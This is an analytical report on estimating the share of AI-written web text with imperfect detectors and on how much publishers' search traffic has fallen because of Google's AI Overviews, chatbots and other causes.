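Estimates also differ because studies count very different kinds of writing as articles. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025, in which roughly 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local outlets. Graphite found about 50% in the same year, in a sample that included any English page with article markup that its software classified as an article or a list. Many of these pages are probably marketing posts that companies publish to attract search traffic.

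### Pages published and pages read

In a simple share of pages, a page on a dog-walking service's website counts as much as one on Wikimedia's. Weighting by PageRank brings the estimate closer to what someone who follows links at random would see. Visokay and colleagues found an AI share of 11.6% in the most central tier of domains and 27.5% in the least central. Weighting each tier's AI share by its average share of PageRank gives an overall estimate of roughly 16% to 21%, compared with 23.6% when every page counts equally.

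Following links at random is only a rough model of how people use the web, since most readers arrive through search engines, apps or bookmarks. He, Ardi and colleagues tested search directly by sending Bing 10,000 how-to queries between February and August 2025, each taken from the title of a wikiHow article. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11.

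In a separate study, Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Its result and that of He, Ardi and colleagues may both be right, because they concern different search engines and Graphite judges single articles rather than sites. How-to questions are also an unusually attractive target for cheaply produced text. Neither study measures how many people read the pages.

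### How much AI makes a page AI-written

Someone may use a chatbot to outline an article, draft it, or correct the grammar, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out, so researchers have to decide which of these uses count. Dolezal and colleagues estimate 35.3% when they include any AI-generated or AI-assisted text, and 17.6% when they include only fully generated text.

Graphite counts an article as AI-written if AI wrote most of it. Mixed cases were rare in its sample, where Pangram detected AI-assisted text in 1.9% of articles and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Dolezal and colleagues, who also used a commercial Pangram model but found that about half of the flagged pages were not fully AI-generated. The teams may have used different versions of the software or converted its scores into categories differently. Until someone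 runs both methods on the same pages, estimates of the amount of fully generated text are less reliable than estimates of text with any AI involvement.

A detector with a stricter cut-off score wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. He, Ardi and colleagues cite tests of Binoculars in which lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the false negative rate from 20% to 27%.

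*SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for mathematical writing with a cut-off so strict that it should flag only one human text in 10,000. In papers posted on the server arXiv before ChatGPT, it flagged 0.008% of proofs. By August 2026 it flagged 17.6% of proofs in new papers. Almost all of those flags must be correct, but the detector probably misses many other AI-written proofs, so the true share is likely higher.

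### Correcting for detector errors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, name two statistics that anyone choosing a detector must consider. The false positive rate $\alpha$ is the share of human texts that the detector flags as AI, and the false negative rate $\beta$ is the share of AI texts that it passes as human. If the true AI share is $s$, the detector flags a share $1-\beta$ of the AI texts and a share $\alpha$ of the others. The observed share is therefore

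$$p = (1-\beta)\,s + \alpha\,(1-s),$$

and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{p-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It matters most when the true share of AI text is small, because more human texts can then be wrongly flagged as AI.

In the first half of 2023, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 1.63% of .com pages. A year earlier, before ChatGPT, they had flagged 1.08%, which estimates $\alpha$, the false positive rate. Nobody has measured $\beta$, the share of AI pages the detector missed, for this sample, so this calculation assumes 10%. The estimated true share is then $(1.63-1.08)/(1-0.0108-0.10)$, or 0.62%. On these figures, humans wrote about 200 of the roughly 304 flagged pages, or two thirds. Assuming that the detector missed 30% of AI pages would raise the estimate to 0.80% but would hardly change the number of false positives.

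By the first half of 2026, the observed share on .com was 9.35%. With the same assumptions, the corrected share is 9.30%, because the AI pages that the detector misses almost offset the human pages that it flags. But the observed share rose nearly sixfold in three years, while the corrected share rose fifteenfold. The fifteenfold figure doesn't depend on the assumed false negative rate, which cancels out as long as it stays constant.

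Correcting for detector error barely changes Graphite's estimate, lowering the AI share from 49.9% to 49.6%. On average, its three detectors misclassified 1.7% of human articles and 1.1% of AI articles. If they had instead missed a hypothetical 20% of AI articles, the true share would be about 62%.

Visokay and colleagues build the same correction into a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the AI share together. They use the pre-2022 control snapshots to estimate a separate false positive rate for each kind of page. This matters because Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of old pages that contained both English and another language. These errors tended to cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates can trigger the detector. As a check, the team ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open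 Pangram had flagged.

Detector errors on later pages are harder to estimate because no recent snapshot is known to be free of AI text. When a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, either AI has written more of them or the detector has become worse at recognising human writing, and researchers can't tell which from the pages alone. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021. With this assumption, their estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% when they varied other parts of the model. With no change in accuracy it was 27.7%, although that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false positive rate drift continuously, it ranged from 9% to 22%. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore greatly understates how wrong the estimate could be.

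Other evidence makes the low end of the pilot's range unlikely. Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 pages from seven snapshots through the commercial detector Pangram 3.3, which makes very few mistakes on old pages, and found a similar rise. But Pangram 3.3 and the pilot's detector come from the same company, so they may share blind spots. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught.

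### How far to trust the detectors

Bestvater and colleagues report that Open Pangram and Pangram 3.3 agreed on 96% of pages. High agreement is easy to reach when most pages are plainly human, since two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two detectors had a kappa of 0.61. If they flagged similar numbers of pages, this implies that both flagged only about half of the pages that either one did.

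The two detectors gave similar totals because their disagreements went in opposite directions and cancelled out across thousands of pages. This can't happen with a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI, and a detector's score isn't enough to establish whether that's true.

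He, Ardi and colleagues use the same principle for whole sites. Their software extracts the main text of 15 pages from a site, removes text repeated across pages, scores the rest with Binoculars, and gives the scores to a simple classifier. To test it, they took sites from 2014 and had language models rewrite the main text of some of them from short descriptions. The classifier mislabelled about 0.1% of the human sites and missed 1.5% of the AI ones. With only one page per site, it missed 15% of the AI sites.

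He, Ardi and colleagues measured those error rates on models released no later than early 2026. In September 2026 they made 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their detector, Binoculars, identified none of them as machine-written. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In another test, the commercial detector Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. But running Pangram on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars, so He, Ardi and colleagues kept Binoculars and call their results lower bounds.

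Their results by date show how detector errors can distort a trend. The share of sites that were mostly machine-written rose from 2.0% among those first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9% in the first half of 2026. The researchers suspect newer models caused the dip. If the detector missed half of the AI sites from early 2026, which is again only an assumption, the true share would be about 42% and the decline would disappear. The latest figure is also based on only 2,839 sites.

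Binoculars adds little to the results of Visokay and colleagues because, in the most recent snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Their estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, and they did not test how well it detects text from 2026 models. If it misses more of this text than their estimate of 23.6% allows for, the true share is higher.

Detectors also differ in how they classify text written partly by a person and partly by AI. Visokay and colleagues tested both tools on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model. The model had written 77% of the words in the median text. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the texts, and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. Pangram's detectors also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had written less than a quarter of the words. A rise in flagged pages could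 therefore partly reflect more people using AI to polish their own writing.

Most detectors are unreliable on short texts. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer. Pangram v3 made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but the tests used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts at each length. A detector with a true error rate of 14% would still get all 20 texts right about one time in twenty. Visokay and colleagues exclude short texts for this reason, so their estimates leave out single posts, comments and reviews.

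Estimates for languages other than English are the least certain. In a test collection covering eight of these languages, Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI texts and the commercial Pangram 4 detected 71%. More than half of the non-English pages in the study are in languages that none of the test collections cover. Depending on the assumptions, the estimated AI share of pages with no English ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%, or up to 22.3% if the detectors' accuracy never changed. English pages have a higher AI share in every version of the model, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

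### Has the growth stopped?

Graphite's series has been flat since early 2025, at 49.6% in the first quarter of that year and 49.9% a year later. Meanwhile, AI's share of the stock of pages has been rising faster. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of English-only pages grew by 6.7 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 10.8 points a year thereafter. The raw .com figures from Bestvater and colleagues rose by 1.7 points between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and by 3.9 points over the following year.

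Some rise in the stock is to be expected even if the flow is flat, because new pages keep diluting the old ones. Let $S$ be the AI share of the stock, $F$ the AI share of new pages, and $g$ the share of the stock that new pages make up each year. Then the stock changes by roughly

$$\Delta S = g\,(F - S)$$

a year. If $F$ and $g$ are constant, $S$ approaches $F$ ever more slowly. Faster growth in the stock therefore means that $F$ or $g$ has risen, that people have rewritten old pages with AI, or that one of the measurements is wrong.

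He, Ardi and colleagues found evidence of both faster publishing and rewriting. Among long-established sites that turned up in their Bing searches, the mostly machine-written ones had a median of 2.3 times as many newly captured addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for other sites. They also compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites. The newer pages looked clearly more machine-written on 14% of the sites, about fourteen times the share expected by chance. Some of the newer pages are new writing, which Graphite would count as new articles, but others have a new date because their owners rewrote them.

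Other kinds of new page may also be catching up with articles. On pages that combine English and another language, the AI share grew by 2.7 percentage points a year up to January 2025 and by 9.2 points a year afterwards. Graphite's sample would not include a firm's service pages or product descriptions.

The plateau could be a detector problem. If the true share of AI articles had risen from 50% to 60% while the false negative rate rose from 1% to 18%, the observed share would have stayed at about 50%. Graphite's tests make this unlikely for the models it checked. It had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the highest miss rate for any detector was 4.9%. But Graphite says it did not test AI drafts that people had edited. The plateau is probably real for articles, while AI text is still spreading through the rest of the web.

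Word counts can be used to check estimates without a detector, but they are difficult to interpret. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The frequency of these words rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 25.7 a year later, and was still 26.0 in early 2026. Em dashes hardly increased until 2025 and then nearly doubled in a year. AI writing therefore appears to have levelled off in 2024 if judged only by vocabulary, but to have taken off in 2025 if judged only by em dashes. Both frequencies depend on which models people use and how hard writers try to avoid sounding like AI.

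### When the detector changes

Graphite's current series replaces one it published in October 2025. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the earlier study used a single detector, Surfer, and counted an article as AI-written if Surfer attributed half or less of it to a person. The newer estimates are 3.3 percentage points lower on average, which changed the headline finding from more AI articles than human ones to equal numbers. The plateau appears in both versions.

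Graphite's figures must have fallen mainly because its three new detectors flag fewer articles than Surfer did. Graphite attributes the drop to averaging the three, but averaging reduces random error without pushing a result in any particular direction. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. Based on the detectors' error rates, if half of all articles were AI-written, Surfer would flag 51.8% and the newer detectors 50.3%. If none were, Surfer would flag 4.2% and the newer detectors 1.7%. The difference in error rates therefore explains 1.5 to 2.5 points of the 3.3-point drop. The rest may come from a different sample of articles, or from error rates that don't hold outside the tests.

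If Graphite had simply switched detectors in January 2026 and joined the two series, the chart would have shown a drop that never happened. The repair is to run both detectors on the same pages for an overlapping period. From the formula for the observed share, results from an old detector (1) and a new one (2) should be related by

$$p_2 = a + b\,p_1, \qquad b = \frac{1-\alpha_2-\beta_2}{1-\alpha_1-\beta_1}, \qquad a = \alpha_2 - b\,\alpha_1.$$

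Researchers can use this without knowing the error rates, by fitting $a$ and $b$ to the months that have results from both detectors and then converting the old series to the new scale. For Graphite's published rates, $a$ is about −2.6 points and $b$ is about 1.02. Subtracting a flat 3.3 points from every month would be slightly wrong, because the gap between the detectors shrinks as the AI share rises.

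The overlap has to include months with little AI text and months with a lot, because one period alone can't separate $a$ from $b$. This is easy for text, since archives hold pages from before ChatGPT. Whoever ran the old detector needs to have saved the exact text they gave it, because extracting the text differently could also shift the results.

An overlap also can't correct for a detector whose accuracy changed during the overlap. If the old detector misses more and more text from newer models, no single pair of $a$ and $b$ will fit every month, so a poor fit can reveal the problem. Researchers who keep one detector for years, as they can with a downloadable model such as Open Pangram, avoid breaks but risk the gradual loss of accuracy that He, Ardi and colleagues saw with Binoculars. Updating a commercial detector reduces that risk, but only if researchers run the old and new versions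 side by side before the company withdraws the old one.

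## How much traffic have websites lost, and how much of the loss is due to AI?

Publishers that use Chartbeat's software received about a third fewer page views from Google Search in December 2025 than a year earlier, and the decline was steeper by summer 2026. The best experiment implies that AI Overviews take away roughly 16% of the clicks that Google would otherwise send to websites, which is less than half of the decline that publishers report. Chatbots, changes to Google's ranking and readers' habits probably account for much of the rest, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

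### What each instrument counts

Chartbeat's clients put its code on their pages, and the code reports each page view and the site the reader came from. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* puts the network at more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries. SimilarWeb and the marketing-data company Semrush extrapolate from user panels and partner data. Pew Research Center and the measurement company Comscore record people's browsing directly.

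| Instrument | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics code (Chartbeat) | Page views on clients' sites, by source | Sites that aren't clients, the source of a visit when the link passes no referrer |
| Estimated visits (SimilarWeb, Semrush) | Approximate visits to almost any site | Accurate numbers for small sites |
| Recorded browsing (Pew, Comscore) | What people did before and after a search | Little-visited sites, people who refuse monitoring, phones in Comscore's panel |

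A page view is also different from a visit. Someone who arrives from Google and opens two more articles adds three page views. Chartbeat credits one to search and two to "internal" traffic. Total page views can therefore stay level while fewer people arrive, if those who do arrive read more.

### How far search traffic has fallen

Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Page views from Google Discover, a feed of articles that phone users see without searching, fell 16%. But total page views fell only 6%, from about 7.64 billion a week in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Chartbeat considers this a normal fluctuation, because 2024 was an unusually busy year for elections.

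The measured loss depends heavily on the starting month. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives a 33% fall in traffic from Google Search between November 2024 and November 2025, based on Chartbeat data from over 2,500 news sites. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) gives a fall of only 21% in search referrals since May 2023, using the same data. Together, these figures imply that referrals were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023 (0.79 / 0.67 = 1.18). Part of the one-year fall was therefore a return from a high point in the month of the US presidential election.

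The election cannot be the main explanation, because the 40% fall in publishers' Google search traffic in the year to July 2026 is measured from July 2025, well after the election. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that the fall in Discover traffic also steepened. Media managers surveyed for the Oxford report had expected search referrals to fall 43% over three years.

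In the third quarter of 2026, the most recent period with figures, search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views, down from 21% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). A smaller share doesn't by itself show that search sent fewer page views, because other sources may have grown (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*). But Rijo also reports that overall traffic held steady. If total page views were the same in both quarters, page views from search fell by 43% (1 − 12/21), close to the 40% for Google Search worldwide. The American publisher Ziff Davis reported a similar decline of about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

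Regional figures are less dependable. PPC Land reports that Central Asia was one of two regions where search held or grew in the second quarter of 2026, but in the third quarter Chartbeat found that search had lost 20 points of share there. A swing that large within three months is more likely to come from a few client sites than from a change in the whole region's habits.

### Small sites and large sites

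Small publishers lost far more. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* gives the two-year falls in search referrals by size:

| Size | Daily page views | Fall in search referrals over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000–10,000 | 60% |
| Medium | 10,000–100,000 | 47% |
| Large | Over 100,000 | 22% |

Large sites, which supply most page views, lost 22% in two years, while the whole network lost 34% of its traffic from Google Search in one. The two-year loss is smaller partly because Google's referrals rose in 2024 before they fell, so the comparison starts from a lower point. Chartbeat also counts Discover as part of search, and Discover fell less.

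The gap between small and large sites may be partly an artefact of how Chartbeat sorted them. If it used each site's size at the end of the two years, a site that dropped from 12,000 daily page views to 8,000 would count as small, and one that grew from 8,000 to 12,000 would count as medium. The small group would then collect sites that had shrunk for any reason. Sorting sites by their size at the start would avoid this. Sorting alone probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 60% against 22%, and a study of chatbot users described below also found the largest losses among little-visited sites.

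Chatbots have not replaced the lost visits. Page views from ChatGPT rose more than 200% in 2025, but chatbots together supply less than 1% of page views on Chartbeat's network. That share is probably an underestimate, because some chatbot apps send no referrer. Chartbeat would count visits from those apps as "dark social", along with other visits from emails, apps and messages that carry no referrer. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) puts dark social at about 7% of traffic in 2024 and 10% in January 2026. Even if chatbot apps caused that entire rise, which is very unlikely, chatbots would supply less than 4% of traffic.

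### Why the same company's data looked stable in August 2025

Search supplied 15.52% of referrals to 565 US and UK news sites in January 2019 and 19.03% in July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025), which summarises Chartbeat data published by the trade publication Press Gazette in August 2025. These figures seem to show no loss, but they count Google Discover as search. By then, Discover sent publishers more readers than Google's search results did, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*.

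Google Search's share of referrals alone fell from about 16% to 10%, according to another set of Chartbeat data reported by PPC Land. The decline began in late October 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries. If the combined share of Search and Discover had stayed at 19% on those sites, Discover's share would have had to grow from about 3% to 9%. An AI summary can replace a click on a search result, whereas Discover chooses articles for people who have not asked a question.

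The series also measured search's share of traffic, and Search Engine Land notes that direct and social traffic were falling at the time. Search could have kept its 19% share while sending fewer readers, if the other sources shrank just as fast.

### Searches that end without a click

*Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click*, by SparkToro, which sells audience-research software, uses SimilarWeb's panel of US desktop and mobile users. In the first four months of 2026, 68.01% of Google searches ended without a click, up from 60.45% in 2024 and roughly 45% ten years ago.

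The long-term trend combines data from three different panels. The 2016 and 2019 figures come from the defunct company Jumpshot, those for 2024 from Datos, and those for 2026 from SimilarWeb. SparkToro's founder calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". The 2026 figure also depends on assumptions, including that two thirds of searches happen on phones and that a mobile search session ends after 10 seconds without activity. It leaves out the Google app, where SparkToro believes even fewer searches lead to a click.

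SparkToro reports that the share of searches without a click rose by 7.6 points and the share with at least one click fell by 9.5 points, from about 41.5% to 32.0%. These two changes should be equal if every search either has a click or doesn't. The share with a click almost certainly fell, but the size of the change since 2024 is uncertain by at least two points.

A search without a click isn't always a lost visit, because the count includes people who rephrase their query and search again, a group that grew by 7.2 points. Some of the clicks SparkToro counts go to Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube, rather than to the open web. The share of searches without a click was already rising long before AI Overviews, as Google added other features that answer questions on the results page.

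### Why Pew's comparison is not a causal estimate

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the 68,879 distinct queries that Pew's 900 panel members made in March 2025. Users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits, and ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

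Google doesn't show AI Overviews at random, so comparing searches with and without them isn't enough to conclude that they halve the number of clicks. *Google's AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word. Somebody who types "facebook" almost certainly wants to visit a site, while somebody who asks how many ounces are in a pound may have been satisfied by Google's older answer boxes. The two groups would click at different rates even if AI Overviews didn't exist.

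The researchers tried to correct for this with a statistical model that takes account of the query's length, whether it is a question, whether it contains a noun and a verb, and how often each person tends to click. The coefficient for an AI Overview is −0.68, which means that the odds of a click are about half as high with a summary ($e^{-0.68} \approx 0.51$). But that number applies to queries with none of the listed features. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the model's other terms bring the coefficient to

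$$-0.68 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 10 \times 0.019 \approx -0.24,$$

assuming that the model uses a plain count of words. The odds of a click are then only about 21% lower. Two of the three adjustments are imprecise, so the 21% is rough, but it suggests a weaker association for exactly the queries that most often trigger a summary.

Even a better model could not adjust for what the person wanted, because browsing records don't contain that information. The researchers collected the search pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches had taken place, so some people may have seen a summary that was gone by then, or seen none where one later appeared. Random errors of this kind would make the gap look smaller than it was. Chapekis and colleagues say that their data can't support causal claims.

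### The same Wikipedia article in three languages

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) makes use of the different launch dates of Google's AI Overviews across countries. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but reached the European Union only in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while German and French Wikipedia have mostly European readers. The paper therefore compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with those to their German versions, and does the same for about 531,000 pairs of English and French articles.

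Their model allows each article in each language its own level of popularity and each month its own effect on all languages. It gives the same result as a simple calculation with four averages:

| Edition | Monthly search visits per article, December 2023–April 2024 | May–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

The English edition kept 84.3% of its search visits and the German edition kept 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.9455, a 5.45% fall relative to the German edition. The same calculation with the French edition gives a 4.82% fall. A before-and-after comparison would have counted the entire 15.7% fall as an effect of AI Overviews, although search visits fell about two thirds as much where Google had not yet launched them.

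Peyronnet cites an effect of about 15% on exposed Wikipedia articles, apparently from an earlier version of this paper. The 27 October 2026 version replaces that figure with the estimates of about 5%, which correspond to roughly 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia a month.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the English and German editions would otherwise have moved in parallel. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant effect when they tested a false launch date of March 2024, before the real one. The result also remains significant if the editions drifted apart for other reasons by up to 40% of the largest monthly change seen before the launch for German, and 35% for French. That margin is fairly thin, because a drift as large as one that had already occurred would make the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three comparisons show a fall,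 but the choice of language can triple the estimate. The comparison with Japanese Wikipedia, which covers a shorter period and a very different readership, gives a fall of 16.53%.

### An experiment that removed the summaries

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the summaries, so differences between queries and between people no longer distort the comparison. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 US Chrome users in January 2026 and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up. Another 396 used Google as normal. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search page.

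Google returned a summary for about 42% of the searches. In those searches, people with the summaries clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid links to other sites per search, and people without them clicked on 0.61, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38%. People clicked on no such links in 72% of searches with summaries and 54% of those without. When Google had no summary to show, the extension changed nothing on the page, and the two groups had similar rates of 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, which is good evidence that the summaries themselves caused the difference. A June 2026 revision put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

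Most of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where they appeared more than 80% of the time. People clicked 0.32 times per search with a summary there, compared with 0.60 when the extension had removed it. Summaries lower down made no difference. Google doesn't place summaries at random, though, so the queries with summaries at the top may also have differed from the others.

The researchers checked the experiment for several possible problems. Over 95% of participants in the two main groups noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure, and about equal numbers in each of these groups dropped out. Many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or installed another to get around it, so the researchers treat the even lower click rate among those who stayed as an exploratory result.

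The participants were paid volunteers from the survey platform Prolific who used Chrome on a desktop and browsed a lot. Phone users may behave differently, because a summary fills more of a small screen. The two-week study was also too short to show whether people search differently once they are used to AI answers. Within those limits, the study is the strongest evidence available.

The Wikipedia and Chrome results fit together better than 5% and 38% suggest. If only American readers saw summaries, if summaries appeared on 42% of their searches, and if each summary removed 38% of clicks, English Wikipedia would lose

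$$0.40 \times 0.42 \times 0.38 \approx 6.4\%$$

of its search visits. With summaries on 18% of searches, the rate that Pew found in March 2025, it would lose 2.7%. The estimates of about 5% fall between the two.

### What Google says

Google disputes that its summaries have cost websites many visits. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that click volumes were "relatively stable" and that reports of decline rested on "flawed methodologies", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Google also says the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

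Reid's statement is about total clicks, whereas the panels measure clicks per search. Both can be right if people search more. By SparkToro's figures, clicks per search fell by 22.9% between 2024 and 2026, so searches would have had to grow by about 30% to keep total clicks constant. Google could settle this with its own logs, but Search Engine Journal notes that Google has published no data to support its claims.

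The Chrome experiment contradicts two possible versions of Google's argument. People who saw AI Overviews searched no more often than people who didn't see them. In Agarwal and Sen's later analysis, visitors who clicked through after seeing a summary stayed no longer than other visitors and were no less likely to leave at once. Participants also rated their search experience the same with and without the summaries. These tests covered only AI Overviews, so searches could still have grown for other reasons.

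Research on news aggregators partly supports Google. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which Google News increased visits to publishers, including one that found that Spanish publishers lost traffic when the service was unavailable in Spain. They also cite a 2026 study in which Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit. Google's total could therefore be stable while news sites lose traffic and a few heavily cited sites gain it. However, an aggregator mostly lists links, while a summary can answer the question, and links inside the summaries attracted only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment.

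This small share also limits how much a publisher can gain by opting out. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and gave the company up to nine months to comply. But as Agarwal and Sen point out, a publisher that opts out still competes with an AI summary written from other sites' pages.

### How much of the fall do AI Overviews explain?

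The experiment makes a rough answer possible. Among its participants, AI Overviews affected 42% of searches and left the other 58% alone. Average clicks per search were therefore

$$0.42 \times 0.38 + 0.58 \times 0.63 \approx 0.53$$

with AI Overviews, and would have been

$$0.42 \times 0.61 + 0.58 \times 0.63 \approx 0.62$$

without them. The reduction is about 16%. This is the entire effect of AI Overviews compared with a world without them, so it covers everything since May 2024. Chartbeat's clients lost 34% of their page views from Google Search in 2025 alone. Even if all of the effect had arrived in that one year, it would explain less than half of the loss.

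Newspapers should lose less than 16% because Google shows few summaries for news searches, but sites that answer health or household questions could lose much more. AI Overviews can't plausibly explain the whole 60% fall in search referrals to small publishers. The experiment implies that referrals would have fallen by only 47% even if every search that might have led to these sites had shown a summary at the top. The rest would need another cause, such as a lower ranking in Google's results.

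Chatbots are another cause of lost traffic. Nicolas Padilla and three co-authors compared 2,041 people in Comscore's panel who began using chatbots regularly between late 2022 and the end of 2023 with people who had not yet started, according to UCLA Anderson Review's description of their working paper. The new users' searches did not change for about 20 weeks, then fell by 21.7% relative to the average before adoption. Searches that began with words such as "how" or "why" declined sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. The busiest 500 websites lost no significant traffic, but the 4.5 million little-visited sites that make up the bottom quarter of all traffic lost 41.8%.

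Those losses apply only to people who use chatbots regularly. SparkToro says over 20% of Americans now use an AI tool at least ten times a month. If each of them searched 21.7% less, total searches would be down by roughly 4%. The figure may be higher by now, since the study's participants used the first generation of chatbots. The study also can't rule out that people already losing interest in web search were more likely to try a chatbot.

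Some of the decline began before AI search. Zhao and Berman found that direct visits to 30 large news publishers were falling before May 2024, while visits from search were broadly stable. Both fell afterwards. This agrees with Clarkson-Bennett's argument about habitual readers and with the experience of publishers whose problems began well before Google changed its results page.

Other changes to search are harder to separate out. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the rate of unpaid clicks fell 41% in a year even for queries without an AI Overview, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Google's ranking updates, more advertising and other features on the results page could all have contributed. AI Overviews could also have contributed indirectly, if people who are used to finding answers on the results page click less even when there is no summary. The Chrome experiment would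 not detect this effect, because everyone in it had already had AI Overviews for over a year.

### What happened to publishers that refused AI crawlers

Publishers can try to limit the damage by refusing AI crawlers, but Zhao and Berman found that large publishers who did so then lost about 7% of their weekly visits. They worked mainly with the 30 newspaper publishers, of which 24 refused AI crawlers at some point. Most of these did so in the second half of 2023. For a group of publishers that first refused in week $g$, the estimated effect in a later week $t$ is

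$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G > t],$$

where $Y$ is the logarithm of weekly visits and $G$ the week in which a publisher first refused. The first term covers publishers that refused in week $g$, and the second those that had not refused by week $t$. If the first group's log visits fell by 0.10 and the second group's by 0.03, the estimated effect would be −0.07.

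| Source of traffic data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 | −0.141 to −0.007 |
| Semrush | −0.069 | −0.145 to 0.007 |
| Comscore | −0.065 | −0.150 to 0.021 |

These estimates cover the first six weeks after a publisher refuses crawlers. Comscore's panel contains only people, so its similar result suggests that the fall isn't simply the loss of the crawlers' own visits. But only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero. The three sources also measure the same few publishers, so any other event that affected those publishers in the same weeks would appear in all three.

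Zhao and Berman ran three placebo tests, each with 50 random draws. In the first, they used a false, earlier refusal date for each publisher that had refused. In the second, they assigned false refusal dates to publishers that never refused. The third repeated the second with a larger comparison group, which added the earlier records of publishers that refused later. In the first and third tests, no draw produced a fall as large as the real one. The second test's results were much noisier, as expected with only six publishers in the main sample that never refused.

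They also checked whether publishers had refused because their traffic was already falling, and found that recent changes in traffic didn't predict a refusal. Nineteen of the 24 publishers made no other change to robots.txt around the same time, and the other five made only minor ones.

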